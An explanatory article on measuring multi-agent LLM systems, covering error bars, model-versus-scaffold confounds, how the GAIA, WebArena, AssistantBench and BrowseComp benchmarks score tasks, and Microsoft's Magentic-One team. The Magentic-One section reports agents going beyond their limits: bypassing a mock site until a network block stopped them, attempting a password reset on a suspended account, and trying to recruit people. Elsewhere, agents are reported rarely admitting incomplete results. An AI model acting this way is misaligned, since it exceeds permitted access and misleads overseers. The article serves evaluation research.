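# Evaluating multi-agent LLM systems on open-ended tasks: what success rates measure and how much the architecture matters

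## What a success rate says about a team of agents

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. When the model writes a request for an action, such as a web search, ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and report the success rate, the share of tasks whose result the scorer accepts. Some developers assign several agents to the same task and let one of them direct the others. A high success rate for such a team may be due to the teamwork, the model, the tools or the amount of computing the team used, and the rate alone does not separate these causes.

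### One task from question to answer

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a benchmark of the same name for general-purpose assistants, includes a sample task with a picture of a pint of ice cream. The assistant must work out how many percent the ice cream's butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard, as Wikipedia reported it in 2020, and give a signed number with one decimal. The correct answer is +4.6.

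A single agent could solve it this way. The model receives the question, the picture and a description of each tool. It works out the fat content from the picture. Then it writes a search request, and the software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model opens the Wikipedia article, identifies it as the current version, requests the one from 2020 and finds the federal standard there. It subtracts, rounds and writes "+4.6".

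The scaffold is everything around the model: the prompts, the tools, the code that runs them and the rule for when to stop. A system is a particular model running in a particular scaffold. NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), but the vocabulary has not settled. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) separates the scaffold (what the model works from, such as its instructions) from the harness (the code that calls the model and executes its requests), while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "agent harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms. The most important point for interpreting scores, also made by Anthropic, is that a test of "an agent" always tests the model and its scaffold together.

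A multi-agent team would divide the ice cream task. An orchestrator, the agent in charge, reads the question and writes a plan. It has a file agent find the fat content and a web agent find the 2020 standard, perhaps has a third agent do the arithmetic, and decides when the answer is complete. The architecture is the part of the scaffold that fixes how many agents there are, what each does and how they communicate. The agents need not use different models. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-agent team built at Microsoft. In its basic configuration, four of the agents used the same model, GPT-4o, with different prompts and tools. The fifth ran code and contained no model.

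If the model is the same, using a team mostly changes what the model can see at each step. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines a single-agent system as one where one model instance does all the perceiving, planning and acting in one sequential loop. An agent that criticises its own drafts still counts as one agent. Its whole history sits in one running record, at least until the record outgrows the model's input. Agents in a team have to share findings through messages, which leave things out. If the file agent reports the fat per serving but forgets the number of servings, the orchestrator either gets the total wrong or spends another round asking. But each agent works from a shorter and more relevant text, several can search at once, and one may catch another's mistake. Whether these advantages outweigh the problems with messages has to be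 measured.

### The success rate and its standard error

The scorer compares the system's answer with +4.6. A system that takes every step correctly and slips in the rounding gets the same zero as one that never opens the picture. Let s be 1 for a task whose result the scorer accepts and 0 for any other. Over n tasks, with one attempt at each, the success rate is the plain average:

p = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

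A different set of n similar tasks would give a somewhat different average. The standard error estimates the typical size of that wobble:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A single pass-or-fail outcome with success probability p has variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent outcomes divides that variance by n, and taking the square root gives the standard error, which is in the same units as the success rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every score and computes the 95% interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. About 95 in 100 intervals built this way would contain the long-run success rate.

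The stronger configuration of Microsoft's agent team, which added OpenAI's o1-preview model, completed 114 of GAIA's 300 test tasks, or 38%. The standard error is √(0.38 × 0.62 / 300), or 2.8 points. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.5 points either way, from about 32.5% to 43.5%. Fourney and colleagues report the same ±5.5. Halving the interval would take four times as many tasks, and with only 50 tasks it would widen to 13.5 points either way.

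The formula also breaks down on small sets. If a system fails all of 20 tasks, p = 0 and the standard error is zero, even though 20 failures don't prove that the system can never succeed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against relying on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the 1.96, with fewer than a few hundred tasks. At 300 tasks the choice of method hardly matters. The Wilson interval, a common alternative for small samples, runs from 32.7% to 43.6% in the same example.

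The right interval depends on which accuracy the score is meant to estimate. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose a system solves the same 114 of 300 tasks every time it is run. Its accuracy on those tasks is exactly 38%, but its accuracy on similar tasks is still uncertain by 5.5 points, because another writer might have picked easier or harder ones. The simple standard error fits accuracy on the wider population and overstates the uncertainty in accuracy on the benchmark itself. Most people who quote a success rate probably want to describe the wider population.

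The interval can be too narrow even for the wider claim, because the formula assumes that tasks are independent. Many benchmarks contain families of related tasks, and a system that fails one task in a family tends to fail the others. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading test with several questions per passage.

The difference between two systems' scores is more uncertain than either score alone. If both score near 38% on 300 tasks, the standard error of the difference is √(2.8² + 2.8²), or about 4 points, and the gap has to reach nearly 8 points before the 95% interval excludes zero. Miller recommends comparing the systems task by task. The same tasks tend to be hard for both, and subtracting their results on each task cancels that shared difficulty. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of results, the threshold falls from 8 points to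 5.5. This requires the result on every task, so a reader who has only two published totals must use the 8-point threshold. Evaluators still mostly report scores with no error bar, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations.

### Model and team in a two-by-two table

Statistical noise is the easier problem, because more tasks reduce it. More tasks do nothing about a comparison that changes two things at once. The numbers in this table are invented:

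| | Alone | In a team | Gain from the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| New model | 60% | 62% | +2 |
| Gain from the new model | +30 | +22 | |

The team adds 10 points with the old model and 2 with the new one, so its contribution depends on the model. Suppose a developer publishes only the 62% and compares it with an older result of 30% for the old model alone. If the team is added first, it accounts for 10 points of the 32-point improvement and the new model for 22. If the model is upgraded first, it accounts for 30 points and the team for 2. Both accounts add up, and deciding between them requires the missing results for the old model with the team and the new model alone.

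When a scaffold raises one model's success rate by 10 points and another's by 2, the 8-point difference is the interaction between model and scaffold. Either the weaker or the stronger model could benefit more. A stronger model may already plan and check its work, which leaves the orchestrator little to add. Or a weak model may be unable to follow the orchestrator's instructions, in which case the team helps only after the model is upgraded. The interaction is harder to measure than either gain because the estimate combines the sampling errors of all four cells. With 300 tasks per cell and no task-by-task pairing, an 8-point interaction has a margin of error of about 11 points. An experimenter would need roughly 560 tasks per cell to distinguish an interaction of that size from zero.

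Real results tables often have the same gaps. The one in *Magentic-One* lists GPT-4 alone at 6.67% on GAIA and the team, which uses GPT-4o and o1-preview, at 38%. That 31-point difference combines the effects of newer models, a web browser, a file reader, a code runner and an orchestrator. The table has no row for GPT-4o working alone with the same tools, so it can't show how much the multi-agent approach contributed. *Magentic-One* nevertheless calls that approach "key" to the system's performance, which may be right.

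### What has to stay fixed

Kim and colleagues criticize earlier studies for changing prompts, tools or computing budgets while comparing architectures. To isolate the effect of the architecture, an experimenter has to hold constant at least the model version, tools, prompts, token budget, tasks and date of the run, though some of these are harder to control than they look.

A product name is not enough to identify a model. Fourney and colleagues give the exact version, gpt-4o-2024-05-13, so others can request the same one while the company still offers it. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, and Kim and colleagues had to leave it out of two of their six benchmarks. How long a model is set to reason before it answers also matters, enough that *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) counts one model at two settings as two models. The company that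 hosts the model can make a difference too. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that hosts may offer the same model with a shorter maximum input or with its weights stored at lower precision, and that total scores may not reveal the change.

Tools can raise a score even without a team. In the Microsoft results table, GPT-4 with plugins scored 14.6% on GAIA, more than double the score of GPT-4 without them. A team with a browser therefore needs a baseline of one agent with the same model, tools and budget.

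Prompts are hard to keep the same across systems because a team needs some that a lone agent doesn't, such as the orchestrator's instructions. Experimenters can keep the task wording and tool descriptions identical, but the other prompts are part of the architecture. If a developer spends months on the team's prompts and an afternoon on the baseline's, the comparison will measure the difference in effort as well as the difference in design. Using identical prompts doesn't always fix this, since a prompt can work well for one system and badly for another. It is probably better to tune both systems equally, and the International Network's guide says that any tuning must use different tasks from those in the final score.

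Models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and a token budget limits how many a system may use. Teams tend to use more tokens than a lone agent, if only because every agent has to read its own instructions and the messages it receives. A lone agent with the same budget could reason for longer, or attempt the task several times and choose among its answers. If it doesn't get that budget, a gain from extra computing will look like a gain from teamwork. Evaluators also have to specify which tokens the budget counts, because a cap on the tokens that models write leaves out the tokens they read, and several agents in a team may read the same page.

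Success rates should be compared on the same tasks, not just the same benchmark. GAIA has 300 questions with hidden answers and about 165 with public ones, and scores on the two sets are not interchangeable. The date of the run also matters because many tasks depend on live web pages, which change. This is presumably why the ice cream question specifies Wikipedia in 2020. A model may also have seen the answers in its training data or may find them online during the run, and either tends to favour whichever system ran later.

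The order in which systems are tested can affect their results, even within one afternoon. Fourney and colleagues describe a system that has to install a missing code library before it can finish a task. The next system to run on that machine finds the library already installed, so it appears to perform better. To prevent this, their evaluation harness (the software that runs the system on each task, logs the run and applies the scorer) starts every task in a fresh virtual environment.

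### The buyer's question and the designer's

An uncontrolled score is still useful to someone choosing a product. They want to know which complete system performs best for its price, and a lucky fit between a model and its scaffold is part of what they are buying. Hardy and colleagues make the corresponding point about models, treating the fit as signal when the goal is to pick a system but as error when it is to rank the underlying models.

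A buyer can choose a system from the overall success rates and prices, but a designer needs the single-agent baseline to see what the architecture adds. In the invented table, the new model in a team is the best of the four systems, but the team adds almost nothing to the model's success rate. Teamwork helps the old model more, yet the new model alone beats the old model's team by 20 points. If a team's developers did not run the single-agent baseline, someone else has to run it while the model is still available.

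## How GAIA, AssistantBench and WebArena set and score their tasks

Fourney and colleagues tested Microsoft's agent team on GAIA, AssistantBench and WebArena. All three give an agent multi-step tasks and score only the end result. GAIA and AssistantBench ask for a short answer, which the agent has to find on the web or, for some GAIA questions, in an attached file. In WebArena, the agent uses working copies of websites and may also have to change something on them, such as a forum post or a project page.

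| | GAIA | AssistantBench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2023 | July 2024 | July 2023 |
| Tasks | 466 | 214 | 812, from 241 templates |
| Split | about 165 with public answers, 300 with hidden ones | 33 for development, 181 for testing | all for testing |
| Difficulty levels | three, by steps and tools | three, by what models could answer from memory | none |
| Human success rate | 92% | none reported | 78% |
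| Credit | all or nothing | partial | all or nothing |

### Tasks with one right answer

Mialon and colleagues wrote the first GAIA questions themselves and paid annotators to add more in the same style. Every answer had to be a number or a few words, stay the same over time and not appear in plain text on the internet. Each question's writer recorded the answer, the steps, the tools and the time taken, and two more annotators then answered it independently. Of 623 drafts, 68% were sound as written (47% among the hardest), and the team corrected or dropped the rest. Each question took about two hours of work.

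GAIA's difficulty levels are based on the steps and tools the question writers recorded using to find each answer. Level 1 questions need at most one tool and five steps, Level 2 questions need several tools and roughly five to ten steps, and Level 3 questions can need any number of either. These boundaries are loose. For example, one published Level 1 question, about the enrolment in a clinical trial, took its writer eight steps.

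GAIA's human success rate is the share of checkers' answers to valid questions that were correct. Each question had two checkers and counted as valid only if at least one of them agreed with the writer, so the human score could not have fallen below 50%. A score of 92% means that one checker was wrong on about one valid question in six. The validity rule favors people in the comparison with AI systems, because it keeps only questions that at least one person has already answered correctly.

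*AssistantBench* (Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) began with web searches that 18 people had recently made and that had taken them at least several minutes. Crowd workers used these as templates for new tasks, changing details such as the actor in a question about the best-rated Daniel Craig film on Netflix. Another 35 people with expertise in fields such as biology and geography contributed tasks from their professional lives. Two authors checked every task. A task is rated easy if GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored at least 0.5 on it without using the web, medium if one did and hard if neither did. The levels therefore depend on what two models from 2024 could answer from their training alone, and a task that needs a lot of browsing can still count as easy.

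To build *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) went through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories and picked four kinds of site: a shop, a forum, a code-hosting service and a content management system. They added a map and a copy of Wikipedia, then wrote tasks as templates with blanks to fill in. Two annotators worked out each text answer, and a third settled disagreements.

Five computer science graduate students tried one task from each of 170 WebArena templates and completed 133 of them (78.24%, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±6 percentage points). Half of their failures were slips, such as giving a distance when the task asked for a travel time, so a careful person could probably do better.

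The templates produce families of related tasks, so the simple standard error over all 812 tasks is too small. But the variants of a template are not identical, and GPT-4 solved all of them for only four of the 61 templates that Zhou and colleagues examined.

### From an answer to a score

GAIA's prompt requires the system to finish with a marked final answer. Numbers must have no thousands commas or units, and text must have no articles or abbreviations, unless the question asks for them. The scorer standardizes the answer's format according to whether the reference answer is a number, text or a list, then gives 1 if the answer equals the reference and 0 otherwise. In an example from Mialon and colleagues, the model's answer has a dollar sign that the reference answer lacks, and it is still marked correct.

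The correct answer to the ice cream question is +4.6. A system that ends with "+4.6" scores 1. One that does the same research and ends with "4.6 percent above the standard" is equally correct but scores 0, because the scorer accepts only a number here. Mialon and colleagues found that models at GPT-4's level followed the format easily, which suggests that such losses were already uncommon in 2023. Formatting losses can still distort a comparison of architectures. If a multi-agent team's orchestrator rewrites the final answer to fit the rules and the single agent has no such step, the team gains points for formatting.

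Occasionally the answer key doesn't follow the format the question specifies. A sample Level 3 question asks for an astronaut's name and minutes in space, with commas as thousands separators, but the published key is "White; 5876". An answer in the requested format, "White; 5,876", passes only if the scorer ignores the comma.

AssistantBench gives partial credit. For text, precision P is the share of the answer's words that are in the key, and recall R is the share of the key's words that are in the answer. The score combines them:

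F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

If the key is "Golden Gate Park" and the system answers "Golden Gate", P is 1, R is 2/3 and the score is 0.8, although the system may have meant the bridge. For numbers, the score depends on the ratio between the answer A′ and the key A:

score = max{0, 1 − log₁₀( max(A, A′) / min(A, A′) )}

An answer that is ten times too high or too low scores 0, but one that is double the true figure scores 0.70, which is generous for a practical question such as what a daycare charges.

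Some tasks ask for several pairs, such as daycare centres and their fees. The scorer scores each fee by the number rule and gives 0 for a centre that appears only in the system's answer or only in the answer key. Suppose the key has two centres. A system lists the first with the right fee, the second with double the fee, and a third centre that is not in the key. The scores are 1, 0.70 and 0, so precision is 1.70/3, recall is 1.70/2 and F₁ is 0.68.

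A system that declines to answer gets 0, the same as for a completely wrong answer. Yoran and colleagues therefore also report the answer rate and the precision, which in this case means the average score on the tasks that the system did answer. Multiplying them gives the headline figure:

accuracy = answer rate × precision

AssistantBench's browsing agent, SPA, answered 35.9% of the test tasks with a precision of 30.9%, for an accuracy of 11.1%. GPT-4 Turbo without web access had a lower precision, 24.8%, but twice the accuracy, 22.2%, because it answered 89.5% of the tasks. Letting the model answer wherever SPA gave up raised accuracy to 25.2% with no improvement in browsing. A multi-agent team that always produces some answer could gain in the same way, so a reader needs the answer rate as well as the accuracy.

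When tasks give partial credit, the standard-error formula for pass-or-fail tasks gives an upper limit on the standard error, because partial scores vary less than all-or-nothing scores with the same average. For an average score of 25.2% on 181 tasks, the 95% confidence interval extends at most 6.3 points either way.

WebArena checks text answers by one of three rules. "Exact match" requires the answer to be identical to the reference answer, such as the name of the customer with the most cancellations. "Must include" accepts any answer that contains the required phrases, such as a customer's name and email address. For "fuzzy match", GPT-4 judges whether the answer means the same as the reference answer, so "2 hour 58 minutes" can match "2h58min".

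If the task is to change a site, a small program inspects the site afterwards. One task is to post a question about whether the user needs a car in New York. The program finds the newest post and checks that its URL contains the path of the NYC forum and its text contains "a car in NYC". The agent can use any sequence of clicks to create the post.

WebArena also includes impossible tasks, such as finding a phone number that the shop does not list. The right response is "N/A". When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 to stop if a task seemed impossible, it wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. Removing that one-sentence instruction raised its overall success rate from 11.70% to 14.41% but lowered its success rate on the impossible tasks from 78% to 44%.

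### What a pass leaves out

GAIA scores only the final answer because, as Mialon and colleagues explain, different routes can lead to the same answer and there is no simple way to grade them. This allows very different architectures to be compared on the same terms, but a pass may come from memory or luck. GPT-4 without tools answered 9.1% of the Level 1 questions correctly. These included some for which the annotators had used a browser, which GPT-4 got right mostly because it had memorised the facts.

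Guessing is easier when there are few possible answers. *VisualAgentBench* (2024), which includes a corrected subset of WebArena, lists a task about whether a driver can reach a Pittsburgh police station within an hour, and an agent that guessed yes or no at random would be right half the time.

The scores also leave out cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares agents on several benchmarks, reports results for the same scaffold with two Claude models on GAIA's public questions. The models' success rates were indistinguishable, at 64.8% and 64.2%, but the first run cost $666 and the second $122.

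Checkers can also miss harmful side effects. In the forum task, an agent could post the question in the wrong forum, then in the right one, and still pass, because the checker reads only the newest post. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends that checkers also inspect the parts of a site that the agent should not have changed. GAIA mostly avoids the problem because its questions never require an agent to post, upload or book anything.

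Short answers can partly represent open-ended work, because a correct one is decent evidence that the system can carry out a long chain of steps. Mialon and colleagues compare their questions to a computation that is laborious to carry out but easy to verify. To reach 5876 minutes in the astronaut question, for example, a system has to recognise a man in a photograph, find his astronaut group and compare the members' time in space, and a mistake at any step is likely to spoil the answer.

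But people rarely specify what they want so completely. Mialon and colleagues concede that a real user would ask a vaguer question and that a useful assistant would cite its sources. Yoran and colleagues left out requests whose answers keep changing, such as which concert tickets are still available. No task in either benchmark requires a report, a plan or a judgement about what is worth finding out.

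Recent models do less well when tested on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models that lead its own index of AI capabilities. This is one employer's standard, but the result suggests that success rates on short-answer tasks are better evidence of how well models find and combine facts than of how well they do open-ended work in general.

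### Errors in answer keys and checkers

A scorer can also give wrong marks to the results it does check. Zhu and colleagues developed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which tests two conditions: whether a positive score means that the agent completed the task, and whether completing the task requires the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. They applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, including GAIA and WebArena but not AssistantBench. Seven had flaws under the first condition and seven under the second. In the airline section of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, because those requests were impossible and the correct outcome was an unchanged database.

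WebArena has a milder form of the same fault. Its "must include" rule checks only that the required text appears in the answer, so an agent can pass by listing many candidates. The GPT-4 judge also accepts an empty reply when the correct answer is "N/A". Zhu and colleagues estimate that these faults inflate scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

Other faults lower scores, and their effect seems to be larger. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reviewed 229 WebArena tasks, out of 684, that three different agents had all failed. It found about 134 faulty tasks, or 20% of the 684. Of these, 75 had annotation errors, including ambiguous instructions, and 59 had evaluation problems. If none of the faulty tasks can be passed, a perfect agent would score about 80%. Because the review covered only failures, it could not count wrong answers that the checkers had accepted.

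Faulty tasks of this kind shrink the measured differences between systems. If 20% of tasks are impossible to pass, a 10-point advantage on the rest becomes an 8-point advantage overall. A comparison of two architectures on the original WebArena will therefore understate any difference between them.

Many of the errors are mundane. *VisualAgentBench* corrected 39 of the 165 tasks in its subset, WebArena-Lite. In one, it changed the answer for the customer with the fifth most orders from Jane Doe to Matt Baker. *Surfer 2* (2025), which presents an agent for operating computers, corrected 71 tasks, including one where the answer key had 24 orders instead of 21.

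Agent developers who correct a benchmark change the test used to score their own agent. *AgentOccam* (2024) therefore ran a competing agent, SteP, with the same modified checkers as its own. Without such a rerun, a higher score could reflect a more lenient test. A human audit can also introduce bias. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers re-examined every failed run and changed it to a pass if the agent had demonstrably met the requirements. They did not review the passes in this step, so the correction could only raise scores. The audit reports the original scores next to the corrected ones, so readers can see how much the correction changed them.

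The most thorough revision is WebArena-Verified, released by the software company ServiceNow. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), it provides audited tasks and answer keys, fixed versions of the data, and checkers that always return the same result for the same run. *Web$hell* (2026) still had to leave out 23 of the 812 tasks because the Wikipedia copy they need could not be downloaded.

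The new checkers also look for particular requests from the browser. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent, Baya, that works through the sites' APIs. Baya can create the forum post a task asks for, but the checker marks the task as failed because the browser never sent the expected request. Scores on the original, Lite and Verified versions are not interchangeable, and a system's score on any of them may depend on how it operates the site.

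### BrowseComp and its fixed-document version

Later experiments on agent teams also use BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI released in 2025. The answers are hard to find but easy to check. InfoQ (2025) reports that human trainers wrote questions with short, indisputable answers. The trainers confirmed that GPT-4o, o1 and an early version of OpenAI's research agent could not answer them, so low scores for those models partly reflect how the trainers chose the questions. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) cut the set to 120 questions so that academic labs could afford to run it.

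A BrowseComp score also depends on the search engine, which the experimenter usually can't inspect or hold constant. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, replaced the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question and its answer, and had it find pages that supported every clue. Student annotators then checked whether the pages were enough to answer the whole question, and looked for more if they were not. The team also added thousands of distracting documents, found through Google searches on related, simpler questions, to make the search harder. Only 830 of the original questions remained. The set is probably a little easier than BrowseComp, because the team removed many questions for which neither o3 nor the annotators could find the evidence.

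When the documents are fixed, an experimenter can change one component at a time. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with BM25, a standard search method that matches words, and 70.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that matches meanings. The same change raised Claude Opus 4's score from 15.5% to 36.1%. Because the search tool affects scores this much, a multi-agent team and its single-agent baseline need to use the same one.

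Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents at once. It answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 14.6% when it had to search with BM25. For that model, almost all of the difficulty lay in finding the documents.

Another of their experiments shows that a scaffold's effect can depend on the model. The search tool normally returned only the first 512 tokens of each document. Adding a tool that opened whole documents raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 8.2 points, from 35.4% to 43.6%, but raised the weaker Qwen3-32B's by only 1.3 points, from 10.4% to 11.7%. The 6.9-point difference between these gains is just outside its margin of error, which is about 5.6 points if the results are not paired by question. GPT-4.1 gained more, apparently because it opened more documents, 1.85 per question compared with 0.27 for Qwen3-32B.

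A collection of 100,000 documents may be a poor substitute for the web. When Chen and colleagues enlarged it to 9.8 million documents, the better search method stayed ahead, but its lead shrank, falling from 6.9 points to 1.7 with Qwen3-32B. They ran this check with only two models, neither of which scored much above 10%, so it provides little evidence of how a strong agent would cope with the larger collection.

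### Scores against people in late 2026

On BrowseComp, AI systems now score far above the human baseline. The blog post *BrowseComp* reports that human trainers solved 29.2% of the questions when they had two hours for each. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% in a multi-agent configuration, citing the company's own documentation. If both configurations ran on all 1,266 questions, the 5.3-point gap is well outside its margin of error of about 2.3 points. Whether the multi-agent architecture explains the gap depends on how many tokens each configuration used. A better architecture could add at most 6.7 points, and some of those may be errors in the answer key.

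The best GAIA result in the October 2025 table of *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* was 64.8%, 27 points below the human score. It came from Claude Opus 4, which was released in May 2025 and has long since been overtaken, so the gap today is probably much smaller or gone. The two scores also aren't directly comparable, because the human score covers all the valid questions, while the leaderboard used only the public ones.

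Newer benchmarks increasingly cover professional work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law and finance. They prefer fields where they expect the best models to matter most, and criticise two other broad benchmarks, GDPval and Agent's Last Exam, for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations.

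Other new tests also have checkable answers but require agents to find all of them. In *MExAS* (Wolfson, 2026), agents must find every relevant item in a large collection, such as every legal case on a point. The task seems well suited to a team because agents can divide the collection among themselves. The best system, built on Claude Opus 5.5, reached an F₁ of 64.4%. Agents running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold rarely acknowledged that their lists might be incomplete, even when they had reviewed less than half of the collection.

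## Magentic-One, a five-agent team tested on three benchmarks

Microsoft Research released Magentic-One, the agent team behind the 38% GAIA score, in November 2024. Fourney and colleagues tested it between August and October of that year with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Newer models have since overtaken both, so the scores are dated, but Microsoft still offers developers the same design. The researchers also published their code, confidence intervals and ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one part of a system and measure the change in score.

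### The orchestrator and its four workers

The orchestrator directs four other agents. WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer opens documents, images and recordings in a read-only viewer, and Coder writes programs. ComputerTerminal, the only agent without a model, runs those programs.

In one GAIA task, an attached image shows a Python script that outputs a web address. The page at that address contains a C++ program, which the team also has to run. FileSurfer copies the script out of the image, Coder analyses it, and ComputerTerminal runs it to get the address. WebSurfer then fetches the C++ code, which Coder analyses and ComputerTerminal runs. The orchestrator then decides that the task is complete and reports the result.

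This arrangement divides the choice of actions between the orchestrator and the workers. A single agent with all the tools might have to pick from dozens of possible actions at every step. Magentic-One's orchestrator only picks a worker and writes an instruction, and the worker picks from its own short list, such as clicking, typing or scrolling. Fourney and colleagues suggest that this may be easier for models, but they did not test the idea separately.

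The drawback is the number of messages, because WebSurfer carries out one browser action per request and reports back with a screenshot and a description. The developers compare this to telephone technical support, where the person who knows what to do can't touch the machine. WebSurfer can avoid some of these exchanges by answering a question about a whole page at once, so the orchestrator doesn't have to keep telling it to scroll down.

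### Two loops and two ledgers

The orchestrator works in two nested loops. It begins the outer loop by writing a task ledger, which lists the facts already given or verified, the facts to look up, the facts to work out and some educated guesses. The guesses let the model use what it remembers without treating it as established. The orchestrator then reads the descriptions of its workers and adds a plan that assigns each step to one of them. The agents don't have to follow the plan exactly.

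The inner loop carries out the plan one action at a time. Before each action, the orchestrator answers five questions, and its answers form the progress ledger:

1. Is the task complete?
2. Is the team repeating itself?
3. Is it making progress?
4. Which worker should act next?
5. What instruction should that worker get?

If the team is repeating itself or making no progress, a stall counter goes up by one. If the counter is at two or below, the orchestrator calls the next worker. Once the counter exceeds two, the orchestrator leaves the inner loop, reviews what went wrong and what it has learned, and revises the task ledger and the plan. The workers then restart without their running records. This clears old confusion, but presumably also loses any finding that the orchestrator left out of the ledger.

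The run ends when the orchestrator judges the task complete or reaches a limit on time or attempts. It then gives a final answer or its best guess, and even a guess may earn some points on AssistantBench.

### A fresh container for every task

Microsoft (2024) released AutoGenBench, the evaluation harness for these tests, in January 2024. It runs each task in a new Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files and software, and saves the logs outside the container.

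Without this isolation, leftover files, like leftover libraries, can bias scores up or down. A later system might find data that an earlier one downloaded and cleaned, or an earlier agent might delete a file that every later task needs. The result on the 200th task would then depend partly on the first 199, which would also violate the independence assumption behind the standard error.

A container does not reset the live web, which GAIA and AssistantBench both use, or by itself stop agents from reaching it. Fourney and colleagues describe several behaviours that a success rate does not record. Some agents noticed that WebArena's imitation of Reddit was not the real site and headed for the real one until a network block stopped them. When a faulty setup kept agents from logging in to another site, they kept trying until the account was suspended, then tried to reset its password. In a few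 cases, agents tried to recruit people to help, once by drafting a freedom of information request.

AutoGenBench can also run every task several times. In Microsoft's example, a pair of GPT-4 agents solved 14, 16 and 15 of the same 16 programming tasks in three runs. But the published intervals for Magentic-One are based on the number of tasks, not on repeated runs, so they don't show how much the score would vary if the same team tried the same tasks again.

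### The scores and their rivals

Fourney and colleagues used the same team for all three benchmarks, changing only the answer-format prompts and some setup, such as the logins for WebArena. They report these success rates in percent, with 95% intervals:

| | GPT-4o only | GPT-4o and o1-preview | Highest-scoring rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (300 tasks) | 32.33 ± 5.3 | 38.00 ± 5.5 | omne v0.1: 40.53 ± 5.6 |
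| AssistantBench, partial credit (181) | 25.3 ± 6.3 | 27.7 ± 6.5 | SPA, with Claude as fallback: 26.4 ± 6.4 |
| AssistantBench, exact answers only (181) | 11.0 ± 4.6 | 13.3 ± 4.9 | SPA, with Claude as fallback: 13.8 ± 5.0 |
| WebArena (812) | 32.8 ± 3.2 | not reported | Jace.AI: 57.1 ± 3.4 |

The other systems' scores come from the public leaderboards in October 2024, and some of those systems had neither open code nor a technical report. Magentic-One and plain GPT-4 were the only systems in the comparison with results on all three benchmarks. This is good evidence of Magentic-One's generality, regardless of what explains its performance.

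The developers call two systems "statistically comparable" if a z-test finds no significant difference between them at the 5% level. The test divides the gap between two success rates by the standard error of that gap:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

A gap is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Magentic-One with o1-preview scored 2.5 points lower than omne on GAIA, which was not a significant gap, so the two count as comparable. But the 95% interval for that gap runs from about 10 points in omne's favour to 5 points in Magentic-One's, so the test could easily have missed a difference large enough to matter.

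Under the same rule, the GPT-4o team is comparable to the o1-preview team, and the o1-preview team is comparable to omne. But the GPT-4o team is significantly worse than omne (z of about 2.1), so "comparable" can't mean "equal". To show that two systems are practically equal, an evaluator has to choose a margin too small to matter, say 5 points, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference in their scores lies within it. With 300 tasks and scores near 40%, the interval extends almost 8 points either way, so even identical scores would not show that the systems are practically equal.

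On WebArena, Jace.AI's 24-point lead over Magentic-One is far too large to be noise. Fourney and colleagues also list WebPilot, which scored 37.2%, as significantly better than Magentic-One. The formula gives a z of about 1.9 for that gap, just short of the usual threshold. The true uncertainty is larger than the formula implies because WebArena's tasks come in related families.

### What o1-preview added

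The two GAIA scores come from the same architecture with different models. In the stronger configuration, o1-preview ran the orchestrator's outer loop and the Coder, while GPT-4o did everything else. The team solved 114 tasks instead of 97, a gain of 5.67 points. The standard error of the difference is

√( 0.3233 × 0.6767/300 + 0.38 × 0.62/300 ) = 0.0389

and z is 0.0567/0.0389, or about 1.46, which is short of significance. The 95% interval for the gain runs from −2 to +13 points.

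This calculation treats the two results as independent samples, although both teams attempted the same tasks. A paired test, McNemar's, uses only the tasks on which the two disagree. If b is the number that only the o1-preview team solved and c the number that only the GPT-4o team solved, then

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

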